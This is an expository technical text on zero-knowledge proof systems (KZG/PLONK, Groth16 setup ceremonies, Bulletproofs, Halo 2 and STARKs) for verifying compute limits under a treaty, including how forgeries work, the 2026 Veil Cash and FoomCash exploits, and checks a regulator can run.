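Anyone can derive the key in three steps:

1. Write out each selector for all n gates, and find the polynomial that takes those values at n agreed points. This gives five polynomials.
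2. Record the wiring, meaning which inputs and outputs must carry the same value, in three more polynomials.
3. Use the powers-of-tau string to compute a KZG commitment to each of the eight.

The eight commitments and τP₂ make up the verification key. The derivation uses no secret or random numbers, so an operator and a regulator in different countries who start from the same circuit and string must get identical keys. Marlin does the same with matrices that describe the circuit's equations.

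To make a proof, the operator commits to polynomials that hold the private values of a, b and c at every gate. It also commits to polynomials showing that the gate equation holds at all n points and that connected wires agree. A hash function generates a random point z, and the operator opens the polynomials at z. The regulator checks that the opened values satisfy the equations. Gabizon and colleagues combine the openings so that the check takes two pairings, whatever the size of the circuit.

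A plain KZG commitment can expose private values. It uses no randomness, so a regulator could guess a set of readings and check whether they produce the same commitment. The operator therefore adds a random multiple of Xⁿ − 1 to each private polynomial. The added term is zero at every agreed point, so it doesn't affect the gates, but it prevents the polynomial's values at other points from revealing the readings.

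Under this arrangement, a legislature can change the reporting rules without a new setup. Changing the limit T doesn't require a new key, because T is a public input. If the law starts counting 8-bit operations at half the weight of 16-bit ones, the circuit needs new gates, so the parties rewrite it and recompute the eight commitments, but they keep the same string.

The parties can also keep using the string after they replace the proof system. Chiesa and colleagues showed how to combine a polynomial commitment scheme with any of a broad class of proof protocols. The resulting system has a universal SRS, which is updatable if the commitment scheme's SRS is. Wang and colleagues list several later systems with universal setups, including Lunar, Basilisk and Gemini. These systems need different numbers of powers, and Lunar needs many powers in the second group as well as the first, so a string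 made for PLONK would not work for it.

### Checking the derived key

If the regulator accepted the operator's key without recomputing it, the operator could cheat without knowing the trapdoor. The operator could derive the key from a circuit that left blank the gate forcing b₈₃ to be a bit. Then b₈₃ could take whatever value made the binary expansion equal T minus the sum, and a fleet with any total would pass. The altered commitment would look as random as the correct one, so the regulator could not detect the change by inspecting the key.

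The regulator can fix this by recomputing the key from the published circuit and comparing the two. Recomputing the key's eight commitments takes about 8n multiplications of curve points, and making one PLONK proof takes between 9n and 11n, so the check takes roughly as much computation as one proof. The regulator has to do it only once per circuit and string. In 2019 Gabizon and colleagues made proofs for circuits of a million gates in under 23 seconds on an ordinary tablet computer. At that rate, a circuit of 67 million gates would take about 25 minutes on a machine with enough memory.

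The comparison works only if both sides translate the written rule into gates the same way, so they need to agree on the exact circuit and the software that produces it. It cannot catch a mistake in the circuit they agreed on, since both sides would derive the same faulty key.

### Length, curve and a single trapdoor

The string needs enough powers to commit to the circuit's polynomials. PLONK counts additions as gates, and Gabizon and colleagues found about two additions per multiplication in common circuits. At that ratio, a fleet circuit with 20 million multiplications would have 60 million gates, or 2²⁶ (about 67 million) after rounding up to a power of two. The version of PLONK with the fastest prover needs about one power per gate, and the version with the smallest proofs needs three. If each power is stored as a 48-byte point, a common size, the string would occupy between 3 and 10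 gigabytes.

Existing strings may be too short. Wang and colleagues put the data for each contribution to Ethereum's KZG ceremony at 7.21 megabytes, which is room for at most 150,000 such points. No one can lengthen a finished string, because an update only changes the powers already there, and Kate and colleagues assume that computing the next power from the existing ones is infeasible. Treaty negotiators should therefore choose a length well above what the first circuit needs, since a string that is too long can be cut, but a longer one would need a new ceremony from the beginning. They also have to choose an elliptic curve early, because Wang and colleagues report no efficient way to convert a string from one curve to another.

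Sharing a string also concentrates the risk. Anyone who holds τ can forge a PLONK proof for any circuit, using the method of the modulo-101 example. The forger commits to arbitrary polynomials, gets z from the hash, picks opening values that satisfy the regulator's equations, and computes the opening proofs by dividing by τ − z. If τ leaked, every operator's filings under every reporting rule would be in doubt, back to the date of the string's last honest contribution. The trapdoor would therefore be worth more to a thief than one that worked for a single circuit.

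Once somebody notices the leak, a single new contributor can make the string sound again for future proofs by keeping its share secret and destroying it. Regular updates limit the damage even if nobody notices, because each honest contribution makes any previously stolen trapdoor useless for forging proofs under the new string.

When many operators file proofs under one string, a company might also try to rework a competitor's published proof into one for its own fleet. Ganesh, Khoshakhlagh and colleagues (2022) showed that PLONK, Sonic and Marlin resist this without modification. Even someone who has seen many proofs cannot produce a new one without knowing a witness for it, including when the string is updatable.

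These guarantees require more than destroying the secret. Chiesa and colleagues point out that binding alone may not be enough for a full proof system, which also needs assurance that whoever made a commitment knows a polynomial of limited degree that corresponds to it. Gabizon and colleagues prove PLONK sound in an idealised model in which an attacker can create new points only by combining the ones it has received. In that model, any method of cheating that passed the regulator's check could be used to compute τ from the string. PLONK also depends on a hash function behaving like a random one, as do the systems that avoid an SRS.

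Proving also takes longer with a universal setup. Gabizon and colleagues estimated that, for circuits with two additions per multiplication, PLONK's prover does about 2.25 times as much work on curve points as the prover in Groth16, which needs a separate setup for each circuit.

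## Groth16 and its ceremony for every circuit

Groth16's SRS encodes the circuit as well as the secret point τ, so the setup does once some of the work that PLONK's prover repeats for every proof. A Groth16 proof is only three curve points.

Groth16 is named after its author and its year of publication, 2016. In *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments*, Groth asked how small a pairing-based proof could be and presented this system as the one with the smallest proofs known at the time.

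### Three points and one equation

Groth16 expresses a circuit as equations over a list of values a₀, a₁, a₂, …. The first value is always 1, the next few are the public inputs, and the rest are private. Each equation sets the product of two weighted sums of the values equal to a third weighted sum. Additions fit inside the sums and need no equations of their own, so a fleet circuit with 20 million multiplications needs about 20 million equations, compared with 60 million gates in PLONK.

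For each value aᵢ, three polynomials uᵢ, vᵢ and wᵢ record its weights across all the equations. The values satisfy every equation if and only if

(Σ aᵢuᵢ(X)) · (Σ aᵢvᵢ(X)) = Σ aᵢwᵢ(X) + h(X)Z(X)

for some polynomial h, where Z is a fixed polynomial that equals zero at one agreed point per equation. The proof tests this only at τ.

A proof consists of points A and C from the pairing's first group and B from its second. (This C is unrelated to the commitment to the readings.) The regulator accepts if

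e(A, B) = e(α, β) · e(vk_x, γ) · e(C, δ).

Here α, β, γ and δ are points in the verification key that hide four more numbers chosen in the setup. Multiplying pairings adds the numbers hidden in them. If each letter stands for the number its point hides, the regulator checks whether AB = αβ + vk_x·γ + Cδ.

An honest operator sets A to α + Σ aᵢuᵢ(τ) and B to β + Σ aᵢvᵢ(τ). If the values satisfy the circuit, the product is

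AB = αβ + Σ aᵢ(βuᵢ(τ) + αvᵢ(τ) + wᵢ(τ)) + h(τ)Z(τ).

The right-hand side of the regulator's check has a place for each part:

- e(α, β) is the same for every proof. It forces A and B to contain α and β, which produces the mixed terms βuᵢ(τ) and αvᵢ(τ). Groth showed that C can balance these terms only if all three points use the same values aᵢ.
- e(vk_x, γ) covers the public inputs. The regulator computes vk_x itself as IC₀ + a₁IC₁ + a₂IC₂ + …, using one IC point from the key for each input and one for the constant. An operator therefore cannot make a proof for one limit and file it under another.
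- e(C, δ) covers the private values and the term h(τ)Z(τ).

The numbers γ and δ keep public and private terms separate. The setup divides the terms for public inputs by γ and the private ones by δ, and the check multiplies by the same factors. If an operator put a public-input term into C, the check would multiply it by δ instead of γ. To hide the readings, the operator adds random multiples of δ to A and B and adjusts C to compensate.

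Someone who knows the setup's secrets can produce a valid proof without any readings by choosing A and B freely and solving for the remaining point, C = (AB − αβ − vk_x·γ) / δ.

### From powers of tau to keys for one circuit

Zcash's first ceremony used a protocol that could not scale beyond a few participants, according to Electric Coin Company's *Improved zk-SNARK Multi-party Computation Protocol*. Most Groth16 projects now use the replacement protocol, which splits the work into two phases.

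The first phase produces a powers-of-tau string that many circuits can share. Groth16 needs a longer string than KZG, with powers in both groups and extra copies of the powers multiplied by α and by β.

A public calculation then combines these points with the circuit's weights to give (βuᵢ(τ) + αvᵢ(τ) + wᵢ(τ))P₁ for each value, as well as the points needed for h(τ)Z(τ). At this stage δ and γ are both 1. γ stays at 1 because the version used in ceremonies needs only one secret number to separate the public terms from the private ones.

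The second phase replaces δ with a number that nobody knows. As *Snarky Ceremonies* sets out, each contributor does the following:

1. Pick a random number δ′.
2. Multiply the points that encode δ by δ′.
3. Divide every private term by δ′.
4. Publish a proof of knowing δ′, then destroy it.

Suppose a private term starts at 70 and δ starts at 1, with arithmetic modulo 101. The first contributor uses δ′ = 7, which changes δ to 7 and the term to 10. The second contributor uses δ′ = 5, which changes δ to 35 and the term to 2. The term times δ is still 70, so honest proofs still verify. Anyone can use pairings to confirm that each δ follows from the one before and that every private term still matches the public calculation.

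Each phase needs its own honest contributor. If everyone in the second phase colluded, they would know δ, which is enough to forge proofs even if τ, α and β remained secret. If everyone in the first phase colluded, they would know τ, α and β, and could forge proofs even if δ remained secret. They could divide the published point for Z(τ)/δ by Z(τ) to get P₁/δ, then use that to build a false C.

This makes Groth16 awkward for a state that joins a treaty in its fifth year. With a KZG string, the newcomer adds one contribution and can rely on the result. With Groth16, a newcomer that distrusts all the first-phase contributors must add to the first phase, and the members must then repeat the second phase for every circuit in use. They can't keep the old second phase because its private terms mix different powers of τ, so nobody can update τ inside them. A newcomer that trusts at least one first-phase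 contributor only has to add its own δ′.

### Which rule changes bring the contributors back

The second phase fixes the circuit's equations and weights, but not the public inputs. For the fleet of 10,000 accelerators, this gives the following results.

| Change | New second phase? |
|---|---|
| New reporting period | No |
| New limit T | No, up to about 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| New operator | No, if the operator's identity is a public input |
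| Newly certified counters | No, if a hash of the certified list is a public input |
| Smaller fleet | No, if the circuit allows empty slots |
| More than 10,000 chips | Yes |
| New chip signature scheme | Yes |
| 8-bit operations count half | Yes, unless the weights are public inputs |
| Chips twice as fast as the A100 | Yes, because a full quarter's reading could exceed 2⁷² |
| Error found in the circuit | Yes |

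The ceiling on T comes from the circuit's fourth condition, which requires the gap between T and the total to fit in 84 bits. If legislators raised T to 10²⁶, an operator with a small total would have a gap too large to fit, and could not prove that it complied. Allowing wider ranges would enlarge the circuit only slightly, since sixteen more bits for each of the 10,000 readings would add about 160,000 equations to a circuit of 20 million.

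The people who draft the rules can therefore avoid many ceremonies by deciding early which quantities might change and making those public inputs. Each public input adds one curve-point multiplication to every check the regulator runs. Counting weights can be public inputs if the counters report each number format separately. A new signature scheme still requires a new ceremony because it changes the circuit's equations.

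A much larger fleet may also outgrow the first-phase string, which nobody can lengthen. The documentation for iden3's *snarkjs*, a widely used toolkit for ceremonies and proofs, gives a maximum of 2²⁸ equations, about 268 million, and links to a finished string of that size with 54 contributions. That string would cover about 134,000 accelerators at 2,000 equations each.

### Naming the operator and the period

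Unlike PLONK, Groth16 lets anyone who sees a proof turn it into a different proof of the same statement. The simplest way is to multiply A by some number and divide B by the same number, which leaves their product unchanged. A further adjustment using δ gives the new proof the same distribution as a fresh one, so nobody can link it to the original.

*Another Look at Extraction and Randomization of Groth's zk-SNARK* proves that someone who has seen other people's Groth16 proofs still cannot prove a new statement without a witness for it. This result assumes that an attacker builds new elliptic-curve points only by combining existing ones.

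The public inputs therefore have to protect a filing against copying. Suppose the statement said only that some fleet's readings totalled at most T. An operator over the limit could take a competitor's filing, re-randomise the proof and submit it as its own. Checking for repeated proofs would not detect the copy. A regulator could check for repeated commitments to the readings instead, but under a treaty with several regulators, they would have to share their filings. An operator could also refile its own proof from an earlier quarter when it was under the limit. If the operator's identity and the period are public inputs, they enter vk_x, and a copied proof fails verification for any other operator or period.

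The circuit must also use both public inputs in its equations. According to *White-Box Weak SE of Groth16*, the guarantee assumes that the polynomials for the public inputs are linearly independent and do not overlap with those for the private values. If the operator's identity appears in none of the equations, its weights are all zero, so its IC point is zero and vk_x is the same whatever name is on the filing. The fleet circuit can avoid this by checking that each counter's certificate names the operator and that each signature covers the period.

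### Two systems that skipped the second phase

The first recorded exploits of live zero-knowledge circuits hit Veil Cash and FoomCash in February 2026. Veil Cash ran pools of cryptocurrency from which users withdrew by proving that they had made a deposit, without revealing which one. FoomCash ran a lottery that released funds on similar proofs. *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected*, by the auditing firm zkSecurity, traces both exploits to the projects' failure to make any second-phase contribution.

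Both projects used snarkjs, which creates a starting key with γ and δ both equal to the base point P₂. The user is then supposed to run a command that changes δ. Until that happens, the last two pairings in the regulator's equation share a point and merge:

e(vk_x, γ) · e(C, δ) = e(vk_x + C, γ).

If γ and δ are equal, an attacker can set C to −vk_x. The sum vk_x + C is then the zero point, so its pairing equals 1 and drops out of the equation. That leaves e(A, B) = e(α, β), which the attacker satisfies by copying α and β from the public key. The check then passes for any public inputs, even when the claim about them is false.

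For example, working modulo 101, let α = 4, β = 9, γ = 1 and vk_x = 20. The forger uses A = 4 and B = 9, so the left side is always 36.

| | No second phase, δ = 1 | δ = 35, unknown to the forger | δ = 35, known to the forger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forger's C | 81 (which is −20) | 81 | 86 (which is −20 ÷ 35) |
| αβ + vk_x + Cδ | 36 | 63 | 36 |
| Result | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |

Skipping the second phase thus had the same effect as holding one and publishing every contributor's share.

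### What was lost

The Veil Cash attacker took 2.9 ETH through 29 withdrawals of 0.1 ETH in one transaction, without having deposited anything. DefiLlama, which tracks funds held in blockchain projects, dates the exploit to 20–21 February and values it at about $5,700. *Default Settings*, published on Rekt, an anonymously written site about cryptocurrency losses, reports that the security firm Decurity then removed 2.025 ETH from the project's other pools to protect the funds. The attacker later returned the 2.9 ETH. The summary of zkSecurity's post puts the loss at 5 ETH, which is close to the theft and the rescue combined, but the body of the post gives 2.9 ETH.

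FoomCash followed on 26 February, on the Ethereum and Base blockchains. Rekt's *The Unfinished Proof* gives the fullest account.

| Funds | Taken by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Veil Cash, 2.9 ETH | Unknown attacker | Returned |
| Veil Cash, 2.025 ETH | Decurity | Returned |
| FoomCash on Base, $320,000 | A researcher known as duha | Kept as a bounty |
| FoomCash on Ethereum, about $1.94 million | Decurity | $1.84 million returned, $100,000 kept as a fee |

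The FoomCash amounts add up to the $2.26 million total that Rekt reports. Estimates from the first two days, before FoomCash's statement of 1 March, ranged from $1.4 million to $1.8 million. The drained funds were in FOOM, the project's own token, so these estimates depended on the price used for it. FoomCash described the returned $1.84 million as 90% of the Ethereum funds, but it was about 95% on the figures that total $2.26 million.

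Accounts also differ on whether this was an attack. Decurity returned the Ethereum funds within hours, which supports its claim of a rescue, but QuillAudits (2026), writing the next day, described an attacker who had converted the tokens and still held the proceeds. The Base withdrawal was closer to a prize claim, because FoomCash had publicly invited anyone whose code could take those funds to do so, with no duty to return any. After duha succeeded, FoomCash demanded 90% of the money, then dropped the demand and later called the episode a rescue. zkSecurity also calls it a rescue, but duha works there. In the end, Veil Cash recovered everything, and FoomCash paid $420,000 in bounty and fees.

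### Comparing the deployed key with the transcript

The fault was a single wrong constant in the key, so reviewing the code would not have exposed it. The verifier computed the right equation, honest proofs passed, and the circuits did not cause the fault. The well-formedness check that protects the operator would also pass such a key, because 1 is a valid value for δ. A compute operator filing under a key like Veil Cash's would have kept its secrets, but the regulator would have had no protection against false proofs.

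The projects' outside reviewers had not checked the key either. Pashov Audit Group audited Veil Cash, but the agreed scope excluded the verifier contract. zkSecurity admitted that the same thing could have happened to one of its own clients. Its clients often do not share their deployment files, and it said it would now insist on seeing them. In an audit of another system that April, OpenZeppelin (2026) listed a properly executed ceremony among its trust assumptions. FoomCash's challenge had been open since June 2025, so a large reward apparently failed to expose the fault for eight months.

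iden3's instructions already warned users not to deploy a key without contributions. In March 2026, developers discussed a proposed change to snarkjs (2026) that would enforce the warning. The software would refuse to export a key in which γ equals δ, and would reject every proof checked against one. The proposal was still open in late April. zkSecurity added a similar test to its own scanner, and the security firm Dedaub searched many blockchains for other affected verifiers. It found none with significant funds or recent activity, though some public code repositories still contained the fault.

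An equality test catches only this exact mistake. If someone set δ to 2, the key would pass, and anybody who guessed the 2 could forge proofs by setting C to −vk_x/2. The regulator needs evidence that people it trusts chose δ, which only the ceremony's transcript can supply. Before accepting a first filing, it should:

1. Compile the agreed circuit from its published source.
2. Check every first-phase contribution, and find at least one from a party it trusts, preferably itself.
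3. Check the final second-phase file against the circuit, the first-phase string and every second-phase contribution, again looking for a party it trusts. snarkjs has a command for the technical part.
4. Match the contributions to records that the contributors published themselves. RISC Zero, which makes proof software, had its contributors post theirs to their own GitHub accounts.
5. Derive the verification key from the checked file and compare it with the key that its own verifier loads.

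The third step would have exposed Veil Cash and FoomCash, which had no second-phase contributions. The last step catches a project that holds a proper ceremony but then installs the wrong file. A regulator that discovers either fault late has to treat every filing under that key as unproven, including the honest ones, and ask operators to generate new proofs from their stored readings.

### The case for Groth16

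A Groth16 proof takes 128 bytes on BN254, the curve most projects use, while proofs in some newer systems take hundreds of kilobytes, according to zkSecurity's *Groth16, Intuitively*. To check a proof, the regulator computes three pairings and one point multiplication per public input, whether the proof covers ten chips or 10,000. It can compute the fourth pairing, e(α, β), in advance and store it.

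In 2021, *Snarky Ceremonies* credited Groth16 with the smallest proofs and fastest verification in the literature. Vac's *Proof Size of Pairing-based SNARKs* lists three later designs, Polymath, Pari and ADY2025, with smaller proofs, but predicts little adoption of new pairing-based systems because a large quantum computer would break them. Such a computer would also break Groth16 by recovering the trapdoor from the public SRS, but it could not extract the readings from old Groth16 proofs, because their zero knowledge holds even against unlimited computing power.

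Groth16 has also had a decade of use and scrutiny. Zcash, Filecoin and Tornado Cash all ran ceremonies for it, and many auditors have examined its implementations. A forged proof can leave no trace, so the lack of recorded exploits before 2026 is only limited evidence that none occurred. For example, Zcash's developers cannot be sure that nobody exploited the counterfeiting flaw in their earlier system, a variant of Pinocchio. Still, Groth16's two known failures came from skipping a step that the instructions required, and a regulator can check for that.

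The need for a new ceremony after each rule change also matters less than it once did. Projects now typically use Groth16 for wrapping, which means producing a compact proof that a proof from another system was checked and found valid. The Groth16 circuit then contains only the other system's checking procedure. A new counting rule or signature scheme changes the first proof but not the Groth16 keys, provided that a fingerprint of the current rules is among the public inputs. Contributors would have to repeat the ceremony only if the first proof system itself changed. However, reusing one Groth16 circuit concentrates the risk in one trapdoor, as a shared KZG string does.

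## Bulletproofs and STARKs, which need no secret

A transparent proof system takes all its parameters from public information. Nobody generates a trapdoor, so the parties have no shares to destroy and no list of contributors to negotiate. *Bulletproofs* (Bünz, Bootle and colleagues, 2017) builds such a system from elliptic curves, which KZG and Groth16 also use. STARKs (scalable transparent arguments of knowledge) rely only on hash functions.

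The regulator still has to check, for Bulletproofs, where the base points came from and, for STARKs, whether a few public numbers are large enough.

### Committing to a total

Bulletproofs work on Pedersen commitments. A Pedersen commitment to a value v uses two curve points, G and H, and a random number r:

V = vG + rH.

The term rH hides v even from someone with unlimited computing power, because every possible v has exactly one r that produces the same V. Adding the commitments to two readings gives a commitment to the sum of the readings.

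This property allows a simpler design for the fleet of 10,000 accelerators. Each counter could commit to its reading, sign the commitment, and give the operator the reading and the random number. The regulator would check the 10,000 signatures outside the proof, add up the commitments and subtract the result from TG, which leaves a commitment to the gap between T and the total. The operator would then only have to prove that this gap is not negative, without the signature checks that fill most of the original circuit. However, the regulator would see which counters reported, and the chips would need firmware that can make commitments and never commits to a reading outside the normal range.

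Confidential transactions, which hide the amounts in cryptocurrency payments, work in much the same way, and Bünz and colleagues designed Bulletproofs mainly for them. A Bulletproofs range proof, which shows that a committed value fits in n bits, contains 2 log₂ n + 9 points and numbers. The fleet's gap takes 84 bits, rounded up to 128, so its proof contains 23 items, or 736 bytes at 32 bytes each. Several operators could also merge their range proofs into one without revealing their totals to each other.

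### If the operator knows how H relates to G

Every point in the group is a multiple of G, so some number x satisfies H = xG. An operator that knows x can open a commitment to any value it likes. Since V = (v + rx)G, it can claim a different value v′ by presenting the random number

r′ = r + (v − v′)/x.

With numbers modulo 101 again, x = 7, a true total of 15 and r = 10, the commitment hides 15 + 7 × 10 = 85. To claim a total of 1, the operator computes r′ = 10 + 14/7 = 12, and 1 + 7 × 12 is also 85. If the totals are in units of 10²⁴ operations, a fleet that performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, over a limit of 10²⁵, now appears to have performed only 10²⁴. The counters' signatures would not expose the lie, because they cover the commitments, which have not changed.

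So x is a trapdoor, and an operator that supplied its own H could forge totals at will. Hashing a public string to the curve prevents this, because it produces H without anyone learning x. A regulator can repeat the derivation in a few steps:

1. Take the curve, the hash function and the string from the text of the agreement. The string could be the treaty's title and a version number.
2. For each base point, hash the string together with the point's index, and read the output as a horizontal coordinate.
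3. If no point on the curve has that coordinate, which happens about half the time, hash again with an attempt number added. If two points share it, choose between them by a fixed rule.
4. Compare the results with the points that the verification software loads.

A programmer could get the second step wrong by hashing the string to a number h and setting H = hG. That derivation is just as public and repeatable, but it reveals to everyone that x = h. The regulator therefore has to read how the code turns a hash into a point, as well as confirm that the code produces the same H.

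Trying many strings would not help a dishonest operator, who would still have to solve a discrete logarithm to find x for any of the resulting points. The operator should repeat the derivation too, because if the regulator could set H to the zero point, the term rH would vanish and the regulator could test guesses about the readings against V.

### The halving step

A Bulletproof combines all of a circuit's gate equations into one claim about an inner product, which is found by multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. The regulator picks random weights, and the operator uses them to combine the equations into a single inner product. If even one equation is false, the result is wrong for nearly all weights. The operator hides the private values by mixing in random lists beforehand.

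The operator could prove the inner product by sending both lists, but for 20 million multiplications the lists would have tens of millions of entries. The inner-product argument halves their length in each round. Suppose the operator has committed to the lists (3, 4) and (4, 5), whose inner product is 12 + 20 = 32.

1. The operator commits to the two cross products, 3 × 5 = 15 and 4 × 4 = 16, in two points L and R.
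2. The regulator picks a random number s, here 2.
3. The operator folds each list into one half as long. The first becomes 3s + 4/s = 8, and the second becomes 4/s + 5s = 12.
4. Both sides compute the new target, 32 + 15s² + 16/s² = 96, which equals 8 × 12.

L and R also contain the terms that turn the old commitment into a commitment to the folded lists, under base points folded in the same way. An operator who claimed an inner product of 33 could also lie about the cross products, but the two sides would then match for at most four of the about 2²⁵⁵ possible values of s. The operator must send L and R before learning s.

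Rounding 20 million multiplications up to a power of two gives lists of 2²⁵ entries, which take 25 rounds to reduce to a single pair of numbers. Each round adds two points to the proof. Bünz and colleagues' formula, 2 log₂ n + 13, gives a proof of 63 items, or about 2 kilobytes.

The regulator's work does not shrink in the same way, because the regulator has to fold the base points too. Bünz and colleagues merge all the folding into one large sum, but that sum still runs over about 67 million points. Doubling the circuit adds 64 bytes to the proof but doubles the time to check it.

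### Halo 2

Halo 2, which Electric Coin Company built for Zcash, combines PLONK's gates and wiring with a polynomial commitment from the same family as Bulletproofs. To commit to f(X) = X² + 3X + 5, the operator computes 5G₀ + 3G₁ + G₂ + rH, where G₀, G₁, G₂ and H are base points produced by hashing. The value f(2) is the inner product of (5, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 4), which is 15, and the halving argument proves it. Checking one proof takes time proportional to the circuit's size, as with Bulletproofs, but Halo 2's design lets a verifier postpone the slow part across many proofs and do it once at the end. Wang and colleagues list as an open problem a commitment scheme that needs no secret and has both constant-size proofs and constant checking time.

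A regulator cannot tell from the name "Halo 2" alone that a system is transparent, because a widely used fork of the code replaces these commitments with KZG, which brings back the powers-of-tau string and its trapdoor. Transparency also does not protect against mistakes in the statement itself, as shown by the 2026 flaw in Zcash's Orchard circuit, which was written for the original Halo 2.

### A computation as a table

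STARKs begin with an execution trace, a table that records a computation one step per row. For four accelerators with readings of 4, 3, 5 and 2, it could look like this:

| Row | Reading | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 12 |
| 4 | 2 | 14 |

Each running total must equal the one above it plus the reading in its own row. Further columns and rules would cover the signatures and ranges.

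For each column, the operator finds the polynomial that passes through its values, then evaluates it at many more points than the table has rows. With four times as many points, the rate is 1/4. The resulting values, or stretched column, form a codeword of a Reed–Solomon code. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at few points, so at this rate any two different columns disagree in more than three quarters of their positions after stretching. Changing one reading therefore changes most of the stretched column, and a regulator that checks a few random positions has a good chance of seeing the difference.

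The operator commits to the stretched table with a Merkle tree. It hashes each row, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one 32-byte root remains. Changing any row would change the root. To reveal a row later, the operator supplies that row and one neighbouring hash for each level of the tree, which is 24 hashes for a table of 2²⁴ rows.

The operator writes each rule as a polynomial that must be zero at every original row, then divides it by a polynomial Z that is zero at exactly those rows. If one running total is wrong, the division leaves a remainder, and the quotient's values do not lie on any polynomial of low degree. The regulator can therefore check the claim about the fleet by testing whether the quotients have low degree.

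Opened rows could reveal readings. A zero-knowledge STARK prevents this by mixing random values into each polynomial and evaluating it only at points outside the original table. Many deployed STARK provers omit these steps because blockchains often use the proofs to compress computation that doesn't need to be secret, so an operator has to confirm that its software includes them.

### Testing the degree

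The low-degree test in most STARKs is FRI, short for Fast Reed–Solomon interactive oracle proof of proximity. Like the inner-product argument, it works by halving. Take f(X) = X³ + 4X² + 3X + 5, and write Y for X². The even powers give 4Y + 5, and the odd powers give Y + 3 once an X has been taken out. The regulator picks a random number α, here 3, and the operator combines the halves into

(4Y + 5) + 3(Y + 3) = 7Y + 14.

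The degree has fallen from 3 to 1. The operator commits to the values of the new polynomial in another Merkle tree and repeats the folding until only a constant is left.

The regulator then checks the folding at random positions. At X = 2, it asks for f(2) = 35 and f(−2) = 7. Half their sum is 21, the value of the even part. Half their difference, divided by 2, is 7, the value of the odd part. The folded polynomial at Y = 4 should be 21 + 3 × 7 = 42, which matches 7 × 4 + 14. If the operator started from values that lie on no low-degree polynomial but still ended with a constant, it must have broken the folding rule at many positions, and each query has some chance of hitting one.

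### Query counts in place of a ceremony

Suppose the operator's values differ from every low-degree polynomial in at least a fraction δ of positions. One query then misses the fault with probability about 1 − δ, and t queries all miss it with probability about (1 − δ)ᵗ. The designer can use this formula only up to the largest δ that folding is known to preserve, since a lucky α might bring bad values closer to a polynomial.

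At rate R, the largest such δ proved for Reed–Solomon codes in general is the Johnson bound, 1 − √R. Before 2025, many designers assumed that δ could go almost to 1 − R, known as capacity. At rate 1/4, ignoring grinding and field-size terms, both explained below, the query counts are:

| Basis for the estimate | δ | Chance that one query misses | Queries for 100 bits | Queries for 128 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
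| Unique decoding (proved) | 3/8 | 5/8 | 148 | 189 |
| Johnson bound (proved) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 100 | 128 |
| Capacity (older conjecture) | 3/4 | 1/4 | 50 | 64 |

A hundred bits of security means a forger succeeds about once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. Each query adds one bit under the Johnson bound and two under the capacity conjecture, so a proof that relies on the conjecture needs half as many queries and is correspondingly smaller.

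If a hash function chooses the queries, an operator working alone can keep trying to forge a proof by changing an irrelevant detail and hashing again until the queries miss every fault. Suppose each of the operator's 10,000 chips could make a billion attempts per second. The fleet would need about two minutes to forge a proof at 50 bits of security and about four billion years at 100 bits. A compute regulator should be especially wary of marginal security levels because the party it regulates owns the hardware needed for such a search.

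Grinding increases the computation needed for each forgery attempt. Before the queries are fixed, the prover must find a number whose hash begins with, say, 20 zero bits. This takes an honest operator about a million hashes per proof, but a forger must repeat it for every attempt, which multiplies the forger's work by about a million and adds 20 bits of security.

The parties to a STARK agreement therefore negotiate over a field, a hash function, a rate, a query count and a grinding level. Either side can read these values in the verification software and work out the security they imply, whereas neither can check that a setup secret was destroyed. If the values prove too weak, the regulator can choose stronger ones without assembling participants for a ceremony, although it should then ask for new proofs of old totals. The hard part is agreeing on what the mathematics guarantees, and the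 understanding of those guarantees changed twice between late 2025 and late 2026.

### The conjectures that failed

Proximity gaps concern the risk of a lucky α. *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) describes roughly this property: for two lists of values f and g, if f + zg is close to a codeword for enough values of z in the field, then f and g must both be close to codewords. In FRI, f and g are the even and odd halves and z is the random α. A value of z is lucky if f + zg is close to a codeword even though f and g are not both close to codewords, and a forger wins if the regulator picks such a value.

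The older conjecture held that such exceptions stay rare almost up to capacity. Crites and Stewart disproved three versions of it in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (November 2025). The first concerned correlated agreement, a stronger form of the proximity gap in which f and g match codewords at the same positions. The second was the "mutual" version that supports WHIR, a newer alternative to FRI. The third, which supported a variant called DEEP-FRI, stated that few codewords can lie close to any given list of values. Crites and Stewart noted that existing results already contradicted it. They proposed weaker replacements that stop at the list-decoding capacity of the finite field in use, which is slightly below 1 − R.

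Ben-Sasson and colleagues submitted their paper a day later, with results in both directions. Some codes have at least about n^1.99 exceptions at or beyond the Johnson bound, where n is the length of the stretched table. They also showed that no fixed power of n bounds the number of exceptions in general, because for any chosen power, some codes have that many exceptions at distances short of capacity. Veridise's *Proximity Gap and Correlated Agreement* linked the sudden run of papers to a new prize for settling the question.

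Within the Johnson bound, the same paper cut the possible exceptions to the guarantee from the order of n² to the order of n. This improves the field-size term that the query table leaves out. Suppose the fleet's table has 2²² rows, stretched to 2²⁴, and the random α comes from a field of about 2¹²⁴ elements, a common size. Ignoring constant factors, the chance of a lucky α was at most 2⁴⁸/2¹²⁴ under the old bound, or 76 bits of security, and is at most 2²⁴/2¹²⁴ under the new one, or 100 bits. Extra queries could not have made up the difference, because a lucky α repairs the forger's values before the queries begin.

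Disproving a conjecture removes the argument for a system's security but does not necessarily provide an attack. Fenzi and Sanso (2025) came closer to an attack on the many systems that take their table values from a small field and their random numbers from a larger extension of it. They showed that, for such codes, classical lower bounds on the number of nearby codewords yield strong attacks that affect the settings used in practice. Systems that use the Johnson bound to set their number of queries do not depend on the conjectures these papers disproved.

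### The theorems of 2026

Positive results beyond the Johnson bound appeared within a year. *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* (Goyal and Guruswami, 2025) had already proved proximity gaps up to capacity for codes with randomly chosen evaluation points. STARKs, however, use highly structured points because the fast algorithms for stretching and folding depend on them.

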